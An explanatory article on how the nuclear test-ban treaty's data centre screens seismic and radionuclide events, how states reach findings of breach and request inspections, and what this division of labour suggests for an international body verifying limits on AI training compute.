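# Reporting the data, judging the breach: the nuclear test-ban model and AI verification

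## What is the nuclear test-ban organization, and what does verifying a treaty involve?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is an international agreement to end nuclear test explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force. The CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, prepares the treaty's verification system and, for now, runs it provisionally. An International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna uses data from monitoring stations around the world to compile reports for governments. Under paragraph 18 in Part I of the Protocol, the technical part of the treaty, governments receive these reports "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgments "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties", the states that the treaty binds (official text in CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022).

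The test-ban organization's staff in Vienna can tell governments where, when and how strongly the ground shook, and how closely the signal resembles an earthquake's. The governments then decide whether somebody tested a nuclear bomb.

### The ban and the bodies behind it

Under Article I, each state party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to cause, encourage or take part in explosions by others. The ban covers all environments and all purposes, civil as well as military. It also has no lower limit on size, as the CTBTO points out in its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The ban restricts only explosions, so a state can keep its warheads, and even design new ones, without breaking the treaty. The preamble rests on the expectation that weapons are hard to improve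 without testing them.

The treaty provides for three organs. The principal one is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. The Executive Council would have 51 members, elected from six regions, and would vote on requests for inspections and consider suspected violations. Governments sit on both of these bodies. The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, is the permanent staff and includes the IDC. It consists of international officials, whom Article II forbids to seek or receive instructions from any government. Paragraph 18 therefore reserves the final say for governments, whether they act through the two political organs or at home.

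At present only the staff side exists, in provisional form. The Conference and the Executive Council have never met, because they cannot do so until the treaty enters into force. Until then, a Preparatory Commission of all the signatory states sets policy, prepares the verification system and promotes ratification. Its Provisional Technical Secretariat began work in March 1997, so the data operation has almost thirty years of practice. By July 2025 the Secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries, and its budget for that year was about $139 million. Since 1997 the Commission has received about $3.1 billion and, by the CTBTO's own reckoning, has spent around 80% of it on verification.

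### Why the treaty is still not in force

The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. They are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the final negotiations took place, and that also had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

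Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The other nine appear in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither.
- Russia signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023. It did so to match its status to that of the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT").

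Outside that group, support is close to universal. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reported that Tonga joined in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Each further ratification from outside the group adds political weight but leaves the legal obstacle unchanged.

The monitoring has gone ahead regardless. The treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The counts below show the numbers planned in the treaty and the numbers the CTBTO had certified by the end of 2025, as given in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified facility meets the technical requirements and counts as an operational part of the network.

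| Type of facility | What it records or does | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, sent to Vienna continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
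| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Analysis of samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **337** | **307** |

That is 91%, and the count has since risen by at least one. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. The station belongs to the United States' share of the network, although the United States has not ratified the treaty. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, and still runs its stations and sends their data to Vienna three years after withdrawing its ratification. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, described this in an interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*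 ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing").

In the same interview, Floyd said the network, designed to detect explosions equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, can now detect explosions of 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. Five hundred tons is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He expects the threshold to keep falling but never to come near zero, although the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. If the network detects nothing, that is only weak evidence that there was no explosion below 500 tons. For these smaller explosions, he pointed to the treaty's other tools: confidence-building measures, consultations between governments and, as a last resort, an on-site inspection, in which an international team visits the area of a suspicious event. States cannot request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

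### Four steps in verifying a treaty

Verifying a treaty involves at least four steps, which different people may carry out to different standards of proof. People often speak of these steps as a single act, for example in a headline that monitors have "caught" a state breaking its word. An invented case shows how the steps differ.

Suppose seismic stations in eleven countries record a tremor. Computers at the IDC match the arrival times, analysts check the match, and a bulletin then lists the tremor's time, magnitude (4.2), and location (in country A, give or take ten kilometers). This is **monitoring**, the collecting and processing of data about activities that a treaty restricts. Nobody has yet had to consider what caused the tremor, and earthquakes go through the same process every day.

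The next step is **characterizing the event**, or working out what kind of event it was. The IDC begins this with event screening, a set of standard tests for setting aside events that look natural or non-nuclear, and its bulletin gives figures for how far each event meets the criteria. Suppose that the tremor was shallow and the tests do not set it aside. It could still be a non-nuclear explosion, and country A's government says that a mining company fired a large charge. Seismologists in neighboring country B, who have their own station near the border, think the blast was too big for any mine. Twelve days later, an IMS station downwind detects traces of radioactive xenon, a gas produced by nuclear explosions but not chemical ones. But reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release it. Country B concludes that the explosion was nuclear, while country C finds the case unproven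 from the same IMS data.

Paragraph 18 leaves both governments free to hold their views. It also divides the work of characterizing an event between staff and states. The IDC can report how the event scores on agreed tests, but states judge whether it was a nuclear explosion and whether it was illegal, even though the first question sounds purely scientific.

A **finding of breach** is a formal conclusion that a state has violated its treaty obligations. It requires agreement that the explosion was nuclear, and also a connection to a state bound by the treaty, which must have either carried out the explosion or failed to prevent it in a place under its control. That connection is fairly easy to make for an explosion in the hills of country A, but it might be the hardest part of the case for one in the middle of an ocean. Article IV treats the two matters separately. It gives an inspection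 team the task of clarifying whether a nuclear explosion took place and, "to the extent possible", gathering facts that might help to identify who was responsible. The team reports the facts, and the Executive Council then considers whether any non-compliance has occurred.

A government can also announce its own conclusion at any time, based on its own evidence. The Korea Times reported that President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. Such an accusation may carry great political weight, but it is one state's view, without the backing of any treaty body.

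The last step is the **response**. Under Article V, the Conference can suspend some of a state's rights under the treaty if that state ignores a request to correct the problem. It can also recommend collective measures to the members or take the matter to the United Nations. In an urgent case, the Council can go to the United Nations directly. A finding of breach doesn't automatically trigger any of these measures. The members might agree that country A had tested a weapon and then do nothing, because A is powerful or because they cannot agree on a penalty. Country B might also cut off trade with A the week after the tremor, before any council had met.

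Separating the steps helps identify what went wrong when a treaty fails. If a country tests and goes unpunished, the stations may have missed the explosion, the analysts may have misread it, the governments may have disagreed about it, or they may have agreed but been unwilling to act. More stations would help detect explosions but would do little to make governments act.

It also shows how uneven the evidence on the CTBT is. Monitoring and event screening run every day and have a record going back decades. The treaty's procedures for finding a breach and responding to one have no record, because the bodies that would use them do not exist yet. The nearest thing to a record is an exercise in Namibia in autumn 2026, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practiced an on-site inspection with an invented test and planted clues, as Floyd told Chernenko. Such an exercise can test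 equipment and procedures, but it cannot show how 51 governments would vote on an accusation against a great power.

### The same division for an agreement on AI

The test ban is of interest here as a possible model for a different kind of agreement, one that limits the training of artificial intelligence. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. For a language model of the usual kind, a common rule of thumb is

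training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take a little over 17 days to do it.

An agreement limiting AI training might forbid any training run above a set amount of compute, or allow such runs only under conditions, such as letting outsiders test the model first. Restricting compute is appealing because large amounts of it require specialized chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, all of which are easier to measure than ideas. The parallel with the test ban is loose, however. The CTBT forbids any nuclear explosion, however small, whereas a training run would break the agreement only if it exceeded the compute limit,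 so a verifier would have to measure the run as well as detect it. The same chips can also run for just as long on permitted work, such as answering questions from a finished model's users.

A government that restricted its own AI developers would want to know that its rivals were doing the same. It probably would not take their word for it, and they would be unlikely to let its inspectors into their data centers. Countries without large intelligence services would have little means of checking at all. For reasons like these, some proposals include an *AI verification body*, an international organization that would check compliance with an agreement limiting AI development. Its designers would have to decide how far along the four steps it may go. It might gather evidence about compute and training, pass that evidence to its member states and leave any finding of breach to them, as the CTBT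 does with nuclear explosions. Or it might have the authority to declare a breach itself. The question is which of these an AI agreement should choose, and how much the test ban can contribute to the answer, given its long record in reporting and lack of one in judging.

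## What does the International Data Centre do with monitoring data before states see it?

Most of the IDC's work on monitoring data is ordinary seismology. In event screening, however, the IDC compares each event with what an explosion would look like, which comes close to making the judgments that paragraph 18 reserves for states.

### From the station to the bulletin

A primary seismic station measures the motion of the ground many times a second. Before the data leave, a device at the station signs them by using a secret key to compute a code from them. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and if it fits, the data came from that station and nobody has altered them on the way. The delivery standard requires at least 98% of the data to arrive and 97% to reach Vienna within five minutes, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), an account written mostly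 by IDC staff.

The IDC's computers process seismic data in ten-minute blocks. The ground is never quite still, so they search for moments when it moves much more than usual. They divide the average strength of the motion over about one second by its average over about a minute, and record a detection when the ratio passes a threshold (between 3.5 and 6 in one example of the IDC's settings). For each detection, they measure the wave's arrival time, strength, direction, and apparent speed across the station. Direction and speed measurements are most reliable at *arrays*, stations with many seismometers spread over several kilometers, because the wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different moment.

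A single detection might come from a nearby quarry, so the computers combine detections from the whole network and search for a place and time of origin that would explain them. They start from a rough location, predict when waves from there should have reached each station, compare the predictions with the recorded arrivals, and adjust the location until further changes make almost no difference. They also calculate a margin of error, shown as an ellipse on the map.

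The IDC uses a points system to decide when a set of detections counts as an event. The first wave to reach a primary array earns 1.0 for its arrival time and 0.4 each for its direction and speed. Two arrays earn 3.6, just over the 3.55 that the automatic lists require. The reviewed bulletin requires 4.6, which in practice means a third station. Auxiliary stations earn no points, but they help locate the event. Once the computers have a preliminary location, they request data from the auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of it (about 3,300 kilometers) and from any others likely to have recorded the event.

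Because data keep coming in, the computers run this search three times and publish a list each time. Analysts then correct the mistakes in the last list, refine its figures and add events the computers missed. Ivan Kitov, a co-author of the 2012 account, estimates in Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, that about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin are based on entries in the last automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, sometimes by searching from scratch.

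| Product | Timing | How the IDC makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event Lists (SEL1, SEL2, SEL3) | 1, 3 and 6 hours after the signals | Computers only, with more late and auxiliary data each time |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Within 10 days at present; within 48 hours once the treaty is in force (both are targets) | Analysts correct and complete SEL3 |
| Standard Event Bulletin (SEB) | After the REB | Computers add screening measurements and results |
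| Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB) | After the SEB | Computers leave out the events that screening has set aside |

The reviewed bulletin omits some seismic events. Kitov works on a method that compares new recordings with the waveform of an earlier event in the same area, which helps pick out similar signals from noise. In experiments at the IDC, analysts checking this method's results confirmed 50% to 70% more events than the bulletin contained. The extra events met the IDC's points rule, but the IDC has no procedure for adding them to the bulletin. What governments read therefore depends partly on which methods the IDC has adopted.

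### Air samples

Seismic waves can reveal an explosion, but they cannot show that it was nuclear. The network depends on its radionuclide stations for that, and they work much more slowly. At a station that collects particles, a pump draws at least 12,000 cubic meters of air through a filter over 24 hours. The filter may then be left for up to a day while short-lived natural radioactivity dies away. A detector then counts the gamma rays from the filter for at least 20 hours. Each radioactive substance gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so the counts identify what the filter caught. According to Coyne and colleagues, the station has 72 hours to report, and the IDC's analysts look for 84 substances that a nuclear explosion can produce.

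An underground explosion may release no particles, but gases escape through cracks more easily. Xenon is especially useful because it does not react with rock or wash out in rain. Some stations therefore separate xenon from the air, measure four radioactive forms of it and report within 48 hours. The treaty calls for 40 such systems when it enters into force. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 26.

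The IDC then sorts the samples into categories by comparing each one with the station's own history. For particles there are five levels:

- Levels 1 and 2 contain only natural radioactivity, at concentrations that are usual for the station (level 1) or unusual (level 2).
- Level 3 contains a relevant man-made substance at a usual concentration.
- Level 4 contains one such substance at an unusual concentration.
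- Level 5 contains several at unusual concentrations, and at least one of them is a product of nuclear fission.

Xenon samples have a simpler scale: A for none, B for an amount within the station's usual range, and C for an unusual amount.

These categories rank samples by how unusual they are for the place where they were collected. The same amount of xenon may be routine downwind of a plant that makes medical isotopes and very unusual on a remote island. A level 5 sample does not necessarily come from a bomb, since a reactor accident also releases fission products. To tell the two apart, analysts compare the amounts of different substances in the sample, because bombs and reactors produce them in different proportions. One of the network's laboratories can also measure the sample again. Even if the evidence clearly points to a bomb, somebody still has to trace the air back to a source and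 match it to a seismic event to work out whose explosion it was.

### Event screening

Screening should set aside non-nuclear explosions as well as natural events, but seismic tests can do only part of this. *mb Variations* (2021) defines screening as rejecting the hypothesis that an event was a single underground explosion. A large chemical blast at one point can be mistaken for a nuclear one because the two produce such similar seismic waves.

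Annex 2 to the Protocol lists measurements that the IDC may use. Eleven are for seismic events, including location, depth, the frequencies in the signal and whether the first wave pushed the ground up or pulled it down. The lists for sound in the ocean, sound in the air and radionuclides are shorter. The IDC applies four seismic criteria, which concern depth, the relative size of two kinds of wave, location offshore and regional characteristics.

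Depth is the easiest criterion to understand. The deepest hole anyone has drilled goes down about 12 kilometers, so an event at 50 kilometers must be natural. But the IDC can set an event aside because of its depth only if the whole margin of error, not just the best estimate, lies below the depth a tester could reach. For many shallow events, the margin is too wide to meet this condition.

Coyne and colleagues call the comparison of wave sizes the most effective criterion. It uses two magnitudes. The *body-wave magnitude*, mb, comes from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and the IDC measures it in the first few seconds after they arrive. The *surface-wave magnitude*, Ms, comes from slower waves that roll along the surface, with about 20 seconds between crests. Both have the form

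magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + a correction for distance,

where A is the amplitude of the wave and T its period. (The correction for mb also allows for depth.) For two waves of the same period, a difference of one unit means that one is ten times larger than the other. Earthquakes tend to produce larger surface waves than explosions with the same mb. An earthquake slips along a fault, often for several kilometers, whereas an explosion pushes outward from a small space almost at once. That is only part of the explanation, and Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, concedes that the physical basis is still not fully understood.

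Neil Selby works at AWE Blacknest, a British center for the seismology of nuclear tests. In 2012 he, Peter Marshall and David Bowers published a revision of the criterion, *mb:Ms event screening revisited*. The same year, Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, presented a version to Working Group B, the Preparatory Commission's forum for technical experts. They start by supposing that the event was an explosion, and then calculate how surprising its surface waves would be:

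Z = [(Ms − mb) + 1.4] / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

Here n is the number of stations. The average explosion in their model has an Ms 1.4 units below its mb, which gives a Z of zero. The 0.15 represents real differences between explosions, which remain however many stations record them. The 0.1 represents noise at a single station, so its effect shrinks as n grows. A high Z means the surface waves are too large for a typical explosion. Z gives a p-value, the probability that an explosion would produce surface waves at least that large.

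Anderson and Selby apply this to North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009, for which they have an mb of 4.62, an Ms of 3.687 and 27 stations:

Z = [(3.687 − 4.62) + 1.4] / √(0.15 + 0.1/27) = 0.467 / 0.392 ≈ 1.19

The p-value is 0.12, meaning that about one explosion in eight would have surface waves this large, so there is no good reason to set the event aside. Koch, writing for the German national data centre, gives slightly different figures from the IDC's reviewed bulletin: an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6 from 15 stations. These give a p-value of about 0.10 and the same conclusion.

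By comparison, a hypothetical earthquake with the same mb, the same number of stations and an Ms of 4.4 would have a Z of 1.18 / 0.392, or about 3.0, and a p-value of about 0.001. Only one explosion in several hundred would have a Z that high. With a cutoff of 0.025, a common choice in statistics, the test would screen out the earthquake and keep the North Korean event.

If the earthquake's Ms were only 3.9, perhaps because it was deep and made weak surface waves, Z would be about 1.7 and the p-value 0.04. The event would not be screened out, even though it was an earthquake. "Not screened out" therefore means only that the event did not look different enough from an explosion. It may have been an earthquake with weak surface waves, a mining blast or a nuclear test.

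Many events never reach this test at all. One of North Korea's own tests has no Ms, according to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), because the IDC found no surface waves that it could connect with the explosion. A poster by three IDC staff members, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, reviews 25 years of screened bulletins and gives the distribution that they expect. Of every 100 events in the reviewed bulletin:

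- 32 are screened out.
- 35 are not considered, because their mb is below 3.5.
- 19 have insufficient data.
- 14 are considered and not screened out.

The screened bulletin keeps the last three groups, which make up about two-thirds of all events. Most of these events are kept because they were too small or too poorly recorded to screen. Even among the final 14%, which were considered and not screened out, almost none are nuclear tests. Anderson and Selby worked with 12,120 IDC events from 2008, a year without a known nuclear test. At that rate, about 1,700 of them would have fallen into this final group.

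That is a good reason for the Protocol to require that the bulletin show numerically how far each event meets the criteria. On a plain list of events "not screened out", the 2009 test and the weak earthquake would look the same, although their p-values are 0.12 and 0.04. It would also impose the IDC's cutoff on every reader. With the scores, a cautious government can keep investigating an event that the IDC narrowly screened out, and a government with only two seismologists can start with the events that look least like earthquakes.

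### Who chooses the criteria?

The scores still depend on a formula that somebody had to choose, and Anderson and Selby's example shows how much can depend on that choice. The standard error (the lower half of the fraction) then in common use did not treat differences between explosions as a separate source of error. When Anderson and Selby applied it to the same magnitudes from the 2009 test, the p-value came out as zero, so screening would have set a real nuclear explosion aside as an earthquake. Removing the 0.15 from the formula raises Z from 1.2 to 7.7.

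The criterion has had other trouble with North Korea's tests. Selby notes that they have unusually large surface waves for their mb, and *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, by Xu, Ni and colleagues, mentions reports that the criterion failed to identify some of them. Seismologists calibrated the criterion on explosions at other sites, so it could also give unexpected results for a new country testing in different rock.

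The choice of cutoff is a judgment about how many missed explosions to accept for a shorter list, which facts about the Earth can't settle. If the model is right, a cutoff of 0.025 will wrongly screen out one explosion in 40. Raising it to 0.15 would screen out more earthquakes, but it would also have screened out the 2009 test. The Centre makes similar judgments when it starts by supposing that an event was an explosion, which keeps doubtful cases in the bulletin, and when it doesn't consider events below magnitude 3.5.

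Even the magnitudes the IDC reports depend on its purpose. Coyne and colleagues explain that the IDC has tuned how it measures mb to detect explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. As a result, its mb is too low for large earthquakes, which take longer than a few seconds to release their energy. For the great Sumatra earthquake of 2004, the IDC's mb was 5.7, against 7.2 from the National Earthquake Information Center in the United States. This is sensible for a body that searches for explosions, since a lower mb makes a large earthquake easier to set aside.

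So the IDC's reports do involve judgment. The stronger argument for their neutrality is that states settle the general rules before they know where the next suspicious event will be, and the IDC applies those rules to every event. Its staff do not choose a threshold for each case, which is where pressure from a powerful government would do the most harm. Under paragraph 17, the screening criteria belong in an operational manual, which the Preparatory Commission drafts and the Conference of the States Parties must approve at its first session. The Commission's members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority after waiting 24 hours.

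The rules can also change without a treaty amendment. Under paragraph 17, the criteria "shall be progressively developed", and the lists in Annex 2 are open-ended, so the IDC can take up measurements not listed there. This flexibility is useful because a criterion that performed poorly on North Korea's tests needs repair. It also means that a technical discussion in a working group can change which events governments see in the screened bulletin.

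This argument has two weaknesses. One is that the Conference has never met to give its approval. In 2015, some 18 years after the Secretariat began work, Selby still described the four criteria as "experimental provisional". The other is that few countries have the expertise to propose a criterion or find the flaw in one, so equal votes on the rules do not give states equal influence over their content. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (Fisk, Bottone and colleagues, 2000) describes how an American contractor, Mission Research Corporation, built seismic screening procedures for the IDC's prototype. The 2012 proposal came from Blacknest, which belongs to Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, and from Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. Nothing suggests that the work was slanted, and it made the screening test less likely to overlook a North Korean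 explosion.

Regional criteria need particular care for the same reason. Under the Protocol, the IDC must supplement its global criteria with others that allow for regional differences. This is scientifically sound because waves fade faster in some kinds of rock than in others. But a rule for one region applies to a few identifiable countries, whose governments would know in advance whom a stricter or looser threshold would affect.

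### What states can do for themselves

A government that distrusts the IDC's criteria does not have to use them. The Protocol gives every state party a right to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all of the network's data, raw or processed, and to all the IDC's products. Regular deliveries and answers to individual requests are free. Because the data are signed, a state can check that a recording is genuine and then repeat the whole analysis without relying on anyone in Vienna. The IDC also has to report on how well the stations, the communication links and its own systems are working, so that a government can tell whether a station detected nothing because it was broken.

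A state may also draw up *national screening criteria*, which the IDC applies automatically to its standard products at no cost. Country B, from the earlier example, might ask for every event within 300 kilometers of its border that is shallower than 15 kilometers and has a p-value above 0.01. The Protocol counts the results as the requesting state's product, so they do not commit the IDC or any other government. If country B wants measurements that the IDC's manual does not include, it can supply its own software, which the IDC will install and run on the same terms.

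A state may ask the IDC for *expert technical analysis* of a particular event. IDC specialists then examine the network's data, together with any other relevant data the state provides, to help it identify the source. This is the closest the staff come to saying "this was an explosion", and the Protocol treats the result as the requesting state's own product. A neighboring paragraph of the Protocol covers special studies, in which the same kind of specialist reviews data to improve the estimates of an event's standard measurements, such as its depth. That paragraph has no clause attributing the result to the state. The drafters apparently thought that the IDC could issue improved measurements as its own, but that any identification of a source should be attributed to a government.

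The two services also differ in who can see the results. The Protocol provides for the IDC to send the results of national screening to the state that asked for them, and does not mention sharing them with others. An expert technical analysis must be available to all the parties. Country B could therefore have the IDC screen events in country A privately for years, but if it asked the IDC's experts to help identify a particular tremor, country A could read their answer.

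Some national data centres do this kind of work themselves. For example, in *Revisiting the Democratic People's Republic of Korea nuclear tests*, Dinescu, Armeanu and colleagues describe how specialists in Romania compared mb with Ms and examined the waveforms of the North Korean tests, using data from the IDC and other agencies. Other governments have the same right to the recordings but no one who can interpret them.

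## How do states get from the data to a finding of breach?

Paragraph 18 leaves "final judgements" to the states parties. Each government can study the data and decide for itself what an event was, and governments already do this with the provisional data. Governments can also act together, in the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties, to address whether a state has broken the treaty. Only this joint procedure can produce a finding of breach, and it is not available until the treaty enters into force.

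### Each government decides for itself

The treaty hardly regulates how a government reaches its own view. It sets no standard of proof and no deadline, and a government need not tell anyone its conclusion. The *national data centre*, the state's office for receiving and analyzing IMS data, usually does the technical work.

Article IV of the treaty gives all parties an "equal right of verification", but not the means to use it. In 2022 the CTBTO's Secretariat started a program, National Data Centres for All, to help every signatory read the data. By the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived a centre since the program began, and 19 had received equipment, according to the CTBTO's annual report for that year. Latvia, a member of the European Union, got its centre in the same year as Somalia, so poverty is not the only reason a state may lack one.

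These figures count only new centres, not all working centres worldwide. They do mean that at least 17 signatories had no functioning centre 25 years after the Secretariat began work. Others still have none. In 2025 the Secretariat translated its form for designating a centre into French, partly for French-speaking states without one. Some centres may also do very little, and the Secretariat is now checking how much IMS data the new ones use.

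The Secretariat also trains analysts, and in 2025 it held 24 training events with over 500 participants. It distributes a software package called NDC in a Box, whose radionuclide version includes the program that the IDC's own analysts use to examine samples, so a small centre doesn't have to write one. But a government that checks the IDC's work with the IDC's software will probably repeat any mistake built into it. The best-equipped centres supply software to the IDC. Norway's has given it a new interface for one of its monitoring programs, and the American centre has provided an interactive analysis tool, which 25 national centres helped to test.

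National centres also practise on invented events in NDC Preparedness Exercises. If analysts agree in an exercise, that is good evidence that they can read the same data the same way, but weaker evidence that they would agree in a real case, where some governments would have information that others lack.

Much of that extra information comes from *national technical means*, a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and national seismic networks. Article IV allows states to use these tools in ways that respect international law, and forbids other parties to interfere with them. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out that a government may be unable to share such evidence without revealing how it was obtained, and that other governments may not understand or trust what it does share. In the earlier example, country B might have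 satellite pictures of trucks at a tunnel in country A, while country C has only the IMS data. B could then conclude that A tested a weapon and C could decline to, even if both reasoned well.

The treaty offers a partial remedy. A state can pay the Secretariat to certify one of its own stations to IMS standards and arrange for the station to sign its data. If the Council agrees, the station becomes a *cooperating national facility*, and the IDC will use its data when a party asks for help with a compliance concern. Country B could do this with its seismic station near the border. C could then check that the recordings were genuine, though this would not help with the satellite pictures.

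Governments may also agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter. Chalmers and Wingo expect states to care about what the violator gained and whether the violation was deliberate. They mention declassified American intelligence documents about a low-yield experiment that went out of control at a Chinese institute in 1993, three years before the treaty opened for signature. If something similar happened under the treaty, one government might make a public accusation while another raised the matter in a private phone call.

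### Asking for an explanation

The treaty encourages the phone call. States "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a concern among themselves or through the organization. Once the treaty is in force, they will have three formal ways of doing so:

- **Ask the suspected state directly.** It must answer within 48 hours. The two governments may inform the Council, but do not have to.
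- **Ask the Director-General**, the future head of the Technical Secretariat, for any relevant information that the Secretariat holds.
- **Ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation.** The Council has 24 hours to pass on the question, the suspected state has 48 to answer, and the Council has another 24 to pass the answer back. All the other parties learn of both the question and the answer.

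If the Council's first answer is inadequate, the state that asked can request another. If that answer is also inadequate, the state can request a meeting of the Council, which may recommend measures under Article V. The Council could therefore act against a state without any inspection. That would make sense if, for instance, a government announced that it had tested a weapon. Article II also obliges the Council to consider any party's concern about non-compliance, whether or not anyone has asked for an inspection.

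The Director-General's part in this is less clear, because the treaty requires "appropriate information" without defining it. Country B can already get all the IMS data, so it would presumably want something more, such as the staff's opinion of what caused the tremor. But the more freely the staff gave that opinion, the closer they would come to judging the event themselves. Chalmers and Wingo found little public sign that the Secretariat has considered how far its staff should go. Working Group B began drafting guidelines and template letters for these exchanges in 2002, shelved them a year later and has not returned to them.

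A state does not have to ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. If it skips this step, it must say why in its request, and the Council's members may want a good reason. Its reason will often be lack of time, because some of the signs inspectors look for, such as aftershocks, fade.

### The timetable for an inspection

A request must give the time and place of the event with their margins of error, a map of the area to inspect, and all the data the request is based on. The data can come from the IMS, national technical means or both. Having to include all the data limits the use of secret evidence. Country B's satellite pictures may have convinced its own ministers, but they can support the request only if B hands them over, and the Director-General must send the request to every party within 24 hours. The parties must protect confidential information, but B may still not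 want every party to have the pictures.

Suppose that the tremor in country A happens on 18 May and the xenon turns up on 30 May. At noon that day B asks A for an explanation. At noon on 1 June, when the 48 hours run out, A replies that a mining company fired a large charge. B does not believe it and requests an inspection at once. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case proceeds as follows:

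| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June, noon | The Council and the Director-General receive B's request |
| 1 June, 6 p.m. | The Director-General informs A and asks it for an explanation |
| 2 June, noon | The Director-General has checked the request and sent it to all parties |
| 4 June, 6 p.m. | A replies |
| 5 June, noon | The Council votes |
| 7 June, noon | The inspectors arrive in A |
| 10 June, noon | The inspectors start work in the inspection area |
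| 30 June | The inspectors send the Council a progress report |
| 3 July | The Council's chance to stop the inspection after that report ends |
| 4 August | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it |
| 13 October | The inspection ends after the longest possible extension |

The treaty counts these periods from different starting points. The Council has 96 hours from the request to vote, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The 25 days for the progress report and the 60-day limit run from the Council's approval. If the Council takes all 96 hours, the team has only two days to get to A, which is entitled to at least 24 hours' notice. The Secretariat therefore begins preparing as soon as the request meets the formal requirements, without waiting for the vote. Even so, the inspectors in this example start work 23 days after the tremor, and more than half of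 that time passes before anyone detects xenon.

Country A cannot avoid the inspection by leaving the treaty, because withdrawal takes six months. If it gave notice on the day of B's request, it would remain a party until 1 December, seven weeks after the last possible day of the inspection. A could still breach its duty to admit the inspectors by turning them away at the airport, and the Secretariat could not force it to let them in.

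The Secretariat has been training inspectors, but the operational manual they would follow is still a draft. By the end of 2025, the Secretariat had 96 people in its current training program and another 140 on its roster from earlier ones, drawn from 74 states, according to the CTBTO.

### Thirty votes out of 51

An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor. Because that number is fixed, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection without any of them voting no. A government that depends on country A for gas or loans could abstain without having to defend A's story about the mine.

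The distribution of seats makes the threshold harder to reach. Africa has ten seats; North America and Western Europe, ten; Latin America and the Caribbean, nine; South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, eight; Eastern Europe, seven; and the Middle East and South Asia, seven. The three largest groups have 29 votes, one too few, so an inspection needs support from at least four of the six regions. This protects states against an inspection pushed through by one alliance, but it also means that B cannot rely on its allies' votes alone.

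B may not even have its own vote. Article IV allows the state that requests an inspection and the state it accuses to take part in the Council's discussion "without voting". This might be meant only for states that are not on the Council. But a nearby paragraph on clarification mentions non-members explicitly and this one does not, which suggests that the two states lose their votes even if they are members. If so, the rule hurts only B, which loses one of the 30 votes it needs, because A would never have voted for an inspection of itself. If both states are on the Council and cannot vote, 20 other members could block the inspection.

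Once the inspection has started, the votes needed change:

| Decision by the Council | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favor |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 in favor of stopping |
| Allow drilling | 26 in favor |
| Extend it beyond 60 days | 26 in favor |
| Overrule inspectors who want to finish early | 34 in favor of overruling them |
| Decide most other matters of substance | 34 in favor |

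A divided Council therefore cannot start an inspection or stop one after the progress report. Country A's best chance of preventing an inspection is in the first four days, when the members have the least information.

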